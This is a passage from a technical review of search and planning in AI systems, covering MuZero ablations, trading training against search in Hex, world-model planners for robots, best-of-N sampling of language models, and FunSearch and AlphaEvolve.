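Search in training raised the median by 43.6 points, and search in the final test added only 9.7. In training, search improved both the learning targets and the training games. One of these uses added 20.0 points alone and the other 21.8, and together they added slightly more than the sum. Cheetah, Sokoban and Go gained more from better learning targets, while the other five tasks gained more from better training games. Presumably a player that searches reaches situations that a weaker player never does, and so has more to learn from. Hero and Minipacman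 did best in the Data variant, which didn't use full search in the learning targets.

Acrobot and Go were large exceptions to the medians. Both benefited strongly from search in the final test, so the result is compatible with AlphaGo Zero's heavy loss. Schrittwieser and colleagues likewise found that longer searches improved play much more in Go than in Ms. Pacman throughout training. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that many popular test environments may not require much planning, even ones that seem to, such as Sokoban. A small loss from removing search may therefore be due more to the task than to the value of planning in general.

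When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to a depth of two steps during training, the policy still learned reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. Giving the finished agents more search, up to 625 simulations per move, lowered the median score by 4.7 points relative to their normal budget (this test left out Go). With an exact simulator in place of the learned model, larger budgets raised the median score by only about 2 points. Ms. Pacman was an exception, with a score that more than doubled, but its simulator also revealed information hidden from the player, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

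### Search without the learned policy

Hamrick and colleagues also took trained agents and replaced their search with *breadth-first search*, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper and ignores the policy. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, even with the exact simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one and pick the one that leads to the highest estimated value. This did much worse than following the policy without search.

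Since the simulator was exact, the errors must have come from the value estimate. The network had learned values mainly for situations its own policy leads to, so its estimates were worst after actions the policy would rarely choose. Breadth-first search explores those actions as much as the good ones. The replacement search also kept the highest value it found on each branch, whereas MuZero averages the values. This second change may have caused part of the collapse, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

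The exact simulator also failed to make up for poor guidance in new situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on unfamiliar ones. Search with the simulator helped, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off well below those of agents trained on the new mazes. Scores began to fall at 125 simulations with the learned model and at 3,125 with the exact simulator.

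A learned model is another possible source of error. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *What model does MuZero learn?*. They trained MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. From each sampled situation, they compared the model's predicted rewards with the real ones for every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the others. The less likely an agent was to take a sequence, the less accurate its model's predictions were. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a model from early in training was also very inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later. A planner that relied on such a model might reject a good plan because the agent had never tried anything like it.

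Researchers ran the search with and without the policy. They replaced the value estimate with random play in the model, so that the estimate could not hide the model's faults. Without the policy, search in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than search in the true model. With the policy, search in the learned model beat the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

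With the true model, extra simulations soon narrowed the gap between guided and unguided search, so computation could partly replace guidance. With the learned model, the gap persisted. He and colleagues explain that the policy also keeps the search on paths where the model is reliable. In Cart Pole, the model did make smaller prediction errors on the paths that guided search explored.

He et al. speculate that the learned model contributes to MuZero's success mainly by helping the network represent values and policies, since the model supports so little planning on its own. Their evidence comes from two simple control tasks and one Atari game. This explanation is harder to reconcile with MuZero's results in Go, where the learned model supported searches a hundred times longer than those in training.

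A later paper, *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024), may explain the difference. The researchers added a network that turns MuZero's internal states back into pictures, to show what the model was predicting. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the pictures stayed accurate for a few imagined moves but had blurred by the twentieth. They were worse in Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, particularly for small moving objects such as the ball. The model was therefore more accurate in the board games, where search also helps most. Guei and colleagues conclude that planning can correct for many of the model's errors, although very large search trees still weaken play. This softens the finding of He and colleagues but doesn't contradict it, because the policy guided the search that corrected the errors.

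### Exchanging search for training

If training can store the results of search in a network, more training should reduce the need for search. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search extra training can replace in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, always with a search tree of 64 positions. He then tested some of the 9×9 models with trees of 1 to 512 positions.

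For each tenfold increase in training computation, a player needed about a fifteenth of the search computation to play equally well. This relation held down to a search tree with a single position, which amounts to no search. At this rate, cutting search 512-fold, down to a single position, would take about 200 times as much training computation to keep the same level of play.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much the system will play. Let $T$ be the computation used in training and $S$ the computation that the finished system will use for search over its lifetime. Multiplying training by ten changes the total from $T + S$ to $10T + S/15$, which is lower if

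$$S > \frac{9T}{14/15} \approx 9.6\,T$$

A system that will play only a few games should put more of its compute into search, while one that will play for years should put more into training. Jones was surprised that search didn't take far less compute than training to gain the same strength. He suggests that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might face.

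Jones also found that, in the range where strength rises steadily, a player with twice its opponent's training computation wins about two thirds of the time. The win rate would be the same if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number won. This resembles drawing $n$ candidates and keeping the best, although Jones acknowledges that the match may be a coincidence.

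Other researchers found a similar relationship between strength and training computation in Connect Four and Pentago (*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, 2024). This supports the general pattern but doesn't test the exchange rate. Hex on a 9×9 board is a fairly small problem, since Jones's program learned to play it perfectly in under three hours on one graphics card. In a larger game, a network may not have room for everything a search would find, in which case the rate would become less favourable as play improved.

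Making better use of each simulation can also reduce the amount of search needed. Danihelka and colleagues (2022), cited by He and colleagues, changed MuZero's planning so that it played Go strongly with only two or four simulations per move. Four simulations can try at most four first moves. If all 361 points on a full-size board are open, the learned guidance has to narrow 361 moves to four or fewer, which is at least 6.5 bits, and the search can add at most 2 bits by choosing among them. If the policy left out the right move, such a system would have little chance of recovering.

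### The policy already contains the results of search

These removal experiments are easy to misread, because the policy that remains after removing the search learned from that same search. AlphaGo Zero's network starts with random weights and improves by playing against itself. At each move, the search produces a probability $\pi_a$ for every move $a$, based on the visit counts. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce

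$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

together with a small penalty for large weights. Here $z$ is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, $v$ is the network's value estimate, and $p_a$ is the probability that its policy gave to move $a$. The first term makes the value estimate match the result, and the second makes the policy match the search. If the policy gave a move 20% and the search gave it 60%, training pushes the policy toward 60%. The next search then starts from the better policy and can look further along the good lines.

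Researchers call this method of closely coupling search and learning *expert iteration*. DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as a program that "becomes its own teacher". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this coupling as one of the main lessons of MuZero.

AlphaGo Zero's training relied heavily on search. In a three-day run, it played 4.9 million games against itself with 1,600 simulations per move, or roughly 1.6 trillion simulations if a game lasts about 200 moves. The bare network in the tournament came from a longer run of 40 days and 29 million games. Its rating of 3,055 therefore shows how much of the benefit of search the network had stored during training, not how well a system can play if it never uses search.

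Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. Since the two networks had the same design, AlphaGo Zero's advantage must have come from what it learned from.

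To measure everything search contributes, researchers have to remove it from training as well as from play. Hamrick and colleagues' One-Step variant comes close, but it still looks one step ahead with a learned model. Schrittwieser and colleagues removed search entirely in an experiment on Ms. Pacman. They kept the network size and amount of training the same but replaced MuZero's method with Q-learning, which learns the value of each action from experience without search. The resulting player learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. The experiment also changed the learning rule, so the difference can't be attributed to search alone.

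Removing the policy from a finished system probably makes guidance look more necessary than it is. The model and the value estimate learned from games in which the policy helped choose the moves, so without the policy, the search reaches situations for which neither had much training. A designer who planned to do without a policy would have trained the other parts on a wider range of situations, or used a planner that doesn't need a policy, like the one in MC-AIXI-CTW.

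The network may still do some search internally after the search program is switched off. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports evidence that a Sokoban agent trained without a search program learned to search internally.

AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go, so it had to learn its policy and value estimate by applying those rules in millions of games. Korf's tables for Rubik's Cube were also derived from the rules, but computing them took an hour on one workstation. AlphaGo Zero's predictor consists of the rules of Go, so someone who had only the predictor would still need to do the 40 days of training.

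## Can a general world model and a planner handle goals the model was not trained for?

MuZero learned its model, policy and value estimate together for one objective, and its model failed on unfamiliar policies. Robotics allows a cleaner test, because engineers can train a world model only to predict recordings of a moving robot accurately, then choose the goal afterwards. Such a model, combined with a planner without learned guidance, can reach new goals that take only a few short movements. Longer tasks need planning at two levels, and bodies with many joints need learned guidance, which carries over to a new goal only if its training covered similar goals.

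### LeCun's case for separate modules

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an architecture for autonomous AI that keeps these parts separate. In the version he presented at a physics colloquium (LeCun, 2022), a perception module estimates the current state of the world and a world model predicts future states. A cost module scores states by "discomfort", and an actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost. The architecture also has a short-term memory and a configurator that adjusts the other modules to the task.

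The argument for this design is that the world model can be reused across tasks. A cup slides and tips in the same way whether the robot's task is to lift it or push it, so a new task should need only a new objective for the planner. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) argues that an agent with such a model can plan in unfamiliar situations, revise its plan as it goes and switch tasks without retraining.

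Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a configurator that sets up the world model, perception, cost and actor for the task at hand, so the world model is not fully separate from the goal. The robot systems below have no configurator and use the same world model for every goal, so they test a stricter separation than LeCun proposed.

### Planning by sampling and refitting

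These systems mostly use *model-predictive control*, which means planning a short sequence of actions, carrying out only the beginning and then planning again from the new situation. To find each plan, many of them use the *cross-entropy method*. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, combine the two as follows:

1. Give every number in the action sequence, such as how far the hand moves to the left, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
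2. Draw several hundred action sequences from these curves.
3. Predict where each sequence leads and score it by its distance from the goal.
4. Keep the best few sequences and refit the mean and spread of each curve to them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times and take the final means as the plan.
6. Carry out the first action, take a new picture and return to step 1.

Suppose the ideal value of one number is 1.5, and the first five draws are −1.2, −0.3, 0.4, 1.1 and 1.7. The best two are 1.1 and 1.7, so the new curve has a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. About two thirds of the next draws will fall between 1.1 and 1.7. The starting curves contain no information about the goal, so only the predictor's scores guide the search toward it.

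Replanning after each action partly compensates for a small search. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) tests this with DINO-WM, a world model built on a pre-trained image network, in Push-T, a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. With a small search budget, the system succeeded 41% of the time when it replanned and 17% when it planned only once. A larger budget raised these figures to 69% and 62%.

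### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

V-JEPA 2 is a video model from Meta. Assran and colleagues trained it on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict an internal representation of the missing parts. This training involved no actions, so the model couldn't learn from it what a robot's movements would do. They then froze the model and trained an action-conditioned predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video. The recordings had no rewards or task labels and included failed attempts.

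The user gives the goal as a picture. The planner minimises

$$E(a) = \lVert P(a; s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

where $a$ is the action sequence, $s$ is the state of the robot's hand, and $z$ and $z_g$ are the representations of the current picture and the goal picture. $P$ predicts the representation that will follow the actions, and the bars add up the absolute differences. The planner looked one action ahead, with 800 samples in each of 10 rounds, and took 16 seconds per action. Each action could move the hand about 13 cm at most.

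The table compares the system with Octo, a policy that imitates demonstrations, in two laboratories that don't appear in the training data. Each number is the average of 20 trials.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, cup / box | Octo, cup / box |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding it | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick it up and place it elsewhere | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

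Both systems always succeeded at moving an empty hand to a target. Assran and colleagues also tried the same kind of planner with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Even with a tenth as many samples, planning took four minutes per action, and the robot never completed a pick-and-place task. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that planning with a smaller model is up to 48 times as fast as with world models built on large pre-trained networks.

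The pick-and-place result depends on human planning. The experimenters supplied three pictures: the hand gripping the object, the object near its destination, and the final goal. The system worked toward the first for four steps, the second for ten and the last for four. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) repeats the task with only the final picture, and the one-level planner failed in all 50 trials with each object. A planner that looks one step ahead is unlikely to fetch the cup if doing so moves the hand away from its position in the goal picture. The simple planner in Extended Tiger failed for a similar reason, because standing up brought a benefit only later.

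That paper's remedy is a second world model that predicts over longer stretches of time. An upper planner searches over *macro-actions*, each a list of four numbers that summarises a stretch of movement. The first predicted state becomes the target for the ordinary planner below. With this addition, and without a learned policy, the robot succeeded 70% of the time with the cup and 60% with the box.

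In Push-T, the benefit grows with the number of steps between the start and the goal:

| Method | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-level planner | 84% | 55% | 17% |
| Two-level planner | 89% | 78% | 61% |
| Best learned policy tested | 55% | 30% | 20% |

The policies in this comparison were also meant to handle many goals, since they accept a goal as input. In mazes with unfamiliar layouts, the two-level planner reached the most distant goals 83% of the time, while the best policy managed 48% and the one-level planner 44%. A general model can therefore handle new situations better than a trained policy, but only if the planner can search far enough ahead. Training does give the two-level planner some help, because its search starts from the typical range of macro-actions in the recordings. That range reflects how the robot usually moves and doesn't depend on the goal.

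### Bodies with many joints

Undirected sampling is less likely to find an action that works as actions become more complex. Suppose an action has seven numbers (three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for its grip) and works only if each is within half a standard deviation of its ideal value. At most about one random draw in 830 would work, so 800 draws would contain about one at best. For two such actions in a row, the rate is at most about one in 690,000. Refitting helps if near misses score better than other failures, but a robot that has fallen over gives the planner little information about how to improve the action.

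*Evaluating model-based planning and planner amortization for continuous control* (Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) tested how much a perfect predictor helps in such cases. The simulated robots were a four-legged "ant" with 8 joints and a humanoid called OP3 with 20. They had to walk forward, walk backward or reach a series of target poses drawn from thousands. The planner had the true reward function, drew 2,000 samples and looked 30 steps ahead, so each plan for OP3 contained 600 numbers.

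Some runs used random proposals. Others used a policy that imitated a successful agent but saw only the robot's own body, not the target. These are average rewards for one of the two planners they tried:

| Predictor | Proposals | Ant, forward | Ant, poses | OP3, forward | OP3, backward | OP3, poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 0 | 197 | 5 | −14 | 9 |
| Exact simulator | Random | 717 | 378 | 12 | 10 | 11 |
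| None | Learned | 615 | 56 | 277 | 318 | 36 |
| Exact simulator | Learned | 1,064 | 373 | 112 | 472 | 178 |
| Learned model | Learned | 1,177 | 420 | 247 | 473 | 170 |
| Near-optimal agent | | 1,580 | 650 | 480 | 570 | 730 |

Planning with the exact simulator and random proposals got the ant almost halfway to near-optimal walking, but OP3 did hardly better than moving randomly. Learned proposals raised OP3's score for walking backward from 10 to 472. Replacing the exact simulator with a learned model then made almost no difference, so the predictor wasn't limiting performance.

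Planning didn't always help. When OP3 walked forward, the learned proposals scored 277 alone but only 112 when combined with the planner and exact simulator. OP3's trials ended when it fell, which Byravan and colleagues suggest made planning harder. In the pose task, OP3's best score in the table is about a quarter of the near-optimal score. Proposals that ignore the target can keep the robot moving sensibly but can't favour the movements that lead to a particular pose.

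Byravan and colleagues next trained a policy that did see the target, using data from the planner. Combining imitation of the planner with ordinary reinforcement learning worked best, and the resulting policy could act without planning and perform just as well. On the pose task, using a policy to propose actions helped the search, but adding a learned value estimate brought no significant improvement.

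### Plans the search missed and plans the model misjudged

A robot may fail because the planner never tried a good plan or because the predictor ranked a bad one above it. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, separated these cases by using tasks with a known solution. After each failure, they scored the known solution with the planner's own cost. If it scored better than every candidate the planner had tried, the search had missed it. Otherwise the predictor had misjudged the candidates. (Finding a missed plan doesn't prove that a larger search would have succeeded.)

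In Push-T, the search caused 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures and 23 of the 28 failures of JEPA-WM, a newer model. Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, gave the opposite result, as the known solution never scored better than the planner's candidates. There, the cost function ranked a random success above a random failure 94% of the time when applied to the image the robot actually reached, but only 54% of the time, close to chance, when applied to the predicted image.

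Better candidates helped a lot where the search caused failures. Jia and colleagues added 100 recorded movements with similar start and end positions to the planner's final 300 candidates. On 96 Push-T tasks, this raised DINO-WM's successes from 62 to 78 and JEPA-WM's from 68 to 82. Switching from DINO-WM to JEPA-WM without the recordings added only 6 successes, so improving the candidates helped more than improving the predictor.

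In Metaworld, averaging the 30 most similar recorded movements without using the model solved 127 of 168 new tasks. Using the model to choose among recorded movements solved at most 87, so a poor predictor can reduce the benefit of good proposals. The cause of failure also changes with distance. Doubling the distance to the goal in Push-T turned half of DINO-WM's failures into misjudgements.

Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* that models that could faithfully predict many actions ahead did not always plan well. More training data helped in every setting, but larger models helped only with real robot data. The cross-entropy method was the best planner overall. Gradient-based planners, which adjust a plan step by step to bring the predicted outcome closer to the goal, did well in Metaworld but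 got stuck in mazes and Push-T, where the way to the goal is less direct.

### Guidance that covers many goals

The same guidance can work for many goals. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to propose plans, using the same kind of unlabelled recordings that the world model had learned from. In training, the state at the end of a stretch of recorded movement served as the goal, so the movement was an example of how to reach it. The network proposes plans for whatever goal picture it receives.

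Liu and colleagues then kept the world models frozen and changed only the source of the plans. In the main test, a simulated ant had to cross a maze. The "new" tasks were start and goal positions that they generated after they finished developing the method.

| Source of the plan | Standard tasks | New tasks | Trillion operations per standard attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step improvement of random plans | 67.6% | 74.7% | 131 |
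| One learned proposal, without forecasts | 44.7% | 45.3% | 0.25 |
| Best of 100 to 200 proposals per level | 78.7% | 87.3% | 1.62 |
| Best of 25 to 100 proposals per level, after small adjustments | 89.1% | 92.0% | 5.11 |

Both the guidance and the predictor matter here. The proposals fail more than half the time without forecasts to choose between them, but with forecasts they beat the unguided search using about 1% of its computation. These figures exclude the computation used to train the proposals. On one of the models, the search's success rate stayed at about 70% even with five times as many random starting plans at the lowest level.

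In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, a single proposal from the learned guidance succeeded every time, while unguided search succeeded about half the time. So with the guidance, the robot didn't need the world model when acting.

### Moving to a different kind of task

Byravan and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against LeCun's view in their transfer experiments. They took a world model trained on one task and used it to help a robot learn another, a setting where a reusable model should help. It gave little improvement over training a new model from scratch, even when the two tasks were the same. They suggest that the planner couldn't make use of a good model without good action proposals.

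Transferring the proposals sped up learning when the task stayed the same, but slowed learning and lowered the final score when the task changed, especially for OP3. Proposals from the forward-walking task were too narrow for the pose task, and proposals from the pose task were broad but hardly ever produced backward walking.

One possible answer is the fast policy in LeCun's design, which acts without planning. *World Models and Planning*, a wiki on this family of models, explains that the results of slow planning could train this policy, but says that no such system has yet done so. Another possible answer, suggested by Liu and colleagues' proposals, is to learn guidance for many goals directly from recordings. But their new tasks were new positions in a maze, which the ant could reach with the kinds of movement already in its recordings. Walking backward was a harder test for the pose-task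 proposals, because it required movements they rarely suggested.

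## How much does a language model's own distribution contribute when its outputs are searched?

Searching a language model's outputs, like planning a robot's movements, is of little use if the proposals never include the right one. The simplest search randomly samples many answers to the same question from the model and keeps one. Although the model learned to predict text, here it serves as the proposal distribution. A separate checker, such as a program that runs the proposed code against tests, serves as both the predictor and the objective.

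### Coverage

Suppose each sample is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right is called *coverage*:

$$\text{coverage} = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each sample has a probability $p = 0.01$ of being correct, 1,000 samples give a coverage, or chance of at least one correct answer, of 99.996%. If $p = 10^{-9}$, the coverage is one in a million, and reaching an even chance would take about 693 million samples. Choosing among 1,000 samples provides at most about 10 bits of selection, while finding a correct answer takes about 6.6 bits in the first case and 30 in the second.

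In a real set of problems, $p$ varies from problem to problem, and the average success rate doesn't show this. If a model solves 16% of problems on the first attempt, it might have a 16% chance on every problem, so that a few more attempts would solve most of them. Or it might always solve the same 16% and never the rest, in which case more attempts would add nothing.

Researchers usually estimate coverage by drawing $N$ samples for each problem, counting the $C$ that are right, and working out what share of all possible groups of $k$ samples would contain a right one:

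$$1 - \binom{N-C}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

With 2 right answers among 10 samples, the estimate for $k = 3$ is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The simpler formula with $p = 0.2$ gives 49%, and its estimates are too low on average.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, with up to 10,000 samples per problem. Their benchmarks included SWE-bench Lite (real software issues), CodeContests (programming competition problems) and MATH (mathematical word problems).

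| Model | Problems | One sample | Many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% with 250 |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% with 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% with 10,000 |
| Eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% with 10,000 |

At the time, the best system with a single attempt solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite, so the weaker DeepSeek model overtook it through repeated attempts alone. Five DeepSeek attempts per issue also cost less than one attempt with the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet ($10.80 versus $51 in total) and solved more of the issues (29.6% versus 26.7%).

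The DeepSeek figures also show that the model had a good chance of solving some issues and a very poor chance of solving many others. If every issue had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, five attempts would have solved 58% of them, about twice the actual figure.

The Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems, but a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited samples it would eventually solve every problem. From ten thousand failures on a problem, we can conclude only that $p$ is probably below 0.03%. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia did badly because its training data contained less code. If so, the training data determined whether search was worth trying.

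These models are now old, so the pattern matters more than the scores. Within a model family, the curves of coverage against the logarithm of the number of samples had nearly the same shape but different starting points. A weaker model therefore needed a roughly constant multiple of a stronger model's samples to reach the same coverage. Jones found a similar trade-off between training and search in Hex.

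### Failures to propose and failures to select

A search can fail because no sample is right or because the system picks a wrong sample over a right one. The chance of success is the coverage (the chance that at least one sample is right) multiplied by the chance of picking a right sample when there is one.

On MATH, Brown and colleagues raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9% to 98.44% by going from 100 samples to 10,000. They also tried to pick an answer without knowing the solution, either by taking the most common answer or by using a *reward model*, a network trained to score answers. Over the same range, the accuracy of the method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%, so its chance of picking a right answer when one was present fell from 49% to 42%.

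Majority voting fails when the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If it gives the right answer 1% of the time and one wrong answer 30% of the time, drawing more samples makes that wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

Automatic tests can also be unreliable. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems that came with correct Python solutions had tests that rejected some of those solutions. On SWE-bench Lite, the tests for 11.3% of the issues gave inconsistent results for the same code.

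Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much these two kinds of failure limit any selection method. They describe the proposals with a coefficient $C$, which measures how much more often an ideal policy gives its answers than the language model does. If the ideal policy always gives one particular answer, and the model gives that answer with probability $p$, then $C = 1/p$. They describe the reward model by $\epsilon^2$, its average squared error over the language model's own answers. For any selection method, there are problems on which the expected reward falls short of the ideal by at least

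$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\epsilon^2}$$

If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the language model gives the right answer only once in 10,000 tries, the guaranteed shortfall is 0.25 even when the reward model's average error is as low as $\epsilon^2 = 0.0001$. A reward model can have this average error while being completely wrong about one answer in 10,000 and exact about the rest. The right answer may be the one it gets wrong, so a rare answer is harder to recognise as well as harder to sample.

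Drawing more samples can even make the result worse. Huang and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, the shortfall from keeping the best-scoring of $N$ samples is at most

$$\frac{C \ln(1/\epsilon)}{N} + \epsilon\sqrt{N}$$

As the number of samples grows, the first term falls because the search finds good answers, and the second rises because it also finds answers that the reward model overrates. With $C = 10$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and the constant set to one, the bound reaches its minimum of 0.08 at about 2,700 samples and rises to 0.32 at 100,000. A matching result shows that the loss does grow this way on some problems. In experiments on school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose and then fell.

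Huang and colleagues also give a method that avoids the decline by choosing answers at random, with probabilities that depend on how far each score exceeds a threshold. This limits how many times more likely any answer can become than it was under the model. The method achieves the best possible guarantee, up to a constant factor. But that guarantee still depends on $C$, so a better way of choosing among the samples can't make up for a model that rarely produces a good answer.

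### How accurate must the judge be?

More elaborate planners use the judge before an answer is complete. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) compares three planners that use CodeLlama-13B to write programs. Re-ranking draws complete programs and keeps the one with the highest score. Iterative correction repeatedly asks the model to revise its best program. Tree search builds a program one piece at a time, extending the partial program with the highest score.

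They first simulated judges of different accuracies by randomly inverting the true score some of the time. Tree search did worse than the other two methods when the judge was right 80% of the time or less, and did better only at around 90%. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

The table shows the share of correct database queries on a set of tasks called Spider. The first judge was CodeLlama-13B, which Chen and colleagues had trained further for judging. The second was the same kind of model with access to the results of running each query. Accuracy is how often the judge gave the correct query in a pair the higher score.

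| Judge | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69.7% accurate | 61.5% | 51.7% | 56.0% |
| 88.5% accurate, sees results | 70.3% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Perfect (simulated) | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |

Without search, the model's most likely query was correct 62.3% of the time, and all three planners scored below this with the weakest judge. With a perfect judge, re-ranking fails only when none of the sampled queries is correct, so the model proposed no correct query in the remaining 29% of cases. Tree search recovered about 5 percentage points of these by directing the model toward promising partial queries.

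Tree search needs a better judge than re-ranking does because an early mistake can commit the search to a bad start. Chen and colleagues examined 61 cases from three sets of tasks in which re-ranking succeeded and tree search failed. In 35 of them, the judge ranked a wrong program above a correct one. In the other 26, the search stopped before it found a correct program. Current judges are probably much better than the ones tested, so the 90% threshold is more useful than the scores. The threshold may also differ for other tasks and for judges whose mistakes are systematic rather than random.

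### FunSearch

For some mathematical problems, a short program can check any proposed solution without error. Google DeepMind's FunSearch used such checks to find previously unknown results. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes its use on the cap set problem, where the goal is to find as many points as possible on a grid with three positions in each dimension, such that no three lie on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points, and there are around $3^{1600}$ possibilities.

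FunSearch searches for a program that builds the set. A fixed skeleton, written by people, adds points one at a time in order of priority and skips any point that would break the rule. Only the function that gives each point its priority changes:

1. The system picks two earlier versions of the function, favouring those with high scores.
2. It shows them to a language model called Codey, which writes a new version.
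3. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it by the size of the set.
4. The system discards programs that fail and stores the rest.

FunSearch also keeps several separate populations of programs and periodically replaces the programs in the worst half of the populations with copies of programs from the better half. After about a million samples, it found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before, but only 4 of 140 runs found a set of that size.

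A million independent draws supply only about 20 bits. The loop can gain much more because each new program starts from earlier successes, so the gains can add up across generations. The lock that shows how many switches are right before the first wrong one allows the same kind of progress.

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports how the system performed with parts missing. Each version had five runs on a related problem whose largest possible solution has 3,003 vectors.

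| Version | Runs that found the full solution |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in each prompt | 1 of 5 |
| A single population | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution, only the first prompt repeated | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder, a weaker model | 0 of 5 |
| Random edits in place of a language model | 0 of 5 |

Five runs are too few to distinguish two successes from none, but the sizes of the solutions are more informative. Removing the skeleton or the evolution made the results much worse. StarCoder still found solutions large enough to improve on the best earlier bound for cap sets. Random edits did much worse than either model and were still at least 240 vectors short after more than 50 million programs, even though the researchers had designed the edits with known good programs in mind.

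So a perfect evaluator and a good search loop weren't enough without a model that writes sensible code, but the exact choice of model mattered less. The researchers also supplied some of the guidance. They noticed a symmetry in one of the programs FunSearch had found and restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which made larger problems tractable.

Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, thought the excitement about FunSearch was unwarranted because neither the technique nor its contribution to mathematics seemed exceptional to him. The technique has since advanced considerably.

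### AlphaEvolve and its simpler rivals

AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, uses stronger models to rewrite larger pieces of code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) present it in *AlphaEvolve* as a way to extend what language models can do on open scientific problems. As in FunSearch, a language model varies successful programs, and the user normally supplies the evaluator (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025).

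AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous method of this general kind needed 49 and had gone unimproved for 56 years. The evolved program had gone through 15 successive changes. *AlphaEvolve* reports that the system also matched the best known construction on 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat it on another 20%.

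Much of the searching in these problems took place inside the programs. The language model often wrote a search program, which then had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. The model contributed ideas about how to search, and ordinary computation tried the candidates. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve similarly. Each proposed program ran for about five hours on one graphics processor, and a separate program then checked the final bound in exact arithmetic to rule out rounding errors.

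*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares code evolution with two much simpler methods to find out how much the evolutionary machinery adds. Plain sampling draws many programs from the model and keeps the best. Sequential sampling draws a batch, then draws another after some of the programs that ran, chosen at random regardless of score, are added to the prompt.

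The main comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, an open system of the same type as AlphaEvolve, because AlphaEvolve's code isn't public. All methods used models from the Gemini 2.5 family and had a budget of $20 per problem. Across nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and sequential sampling did so on six. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, probably with a smaller budget.

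The one large exception was the kissing problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one, here in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve reached 593, the simple methods 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. Gideoni and colleagues expected repeated improvement to help on this problem because, they note, a language model's first answers often just list vectors without extending known constructions. AlphaEvolve's larger budget and the expert knowledge in its set-up may also have contributed to the gap.

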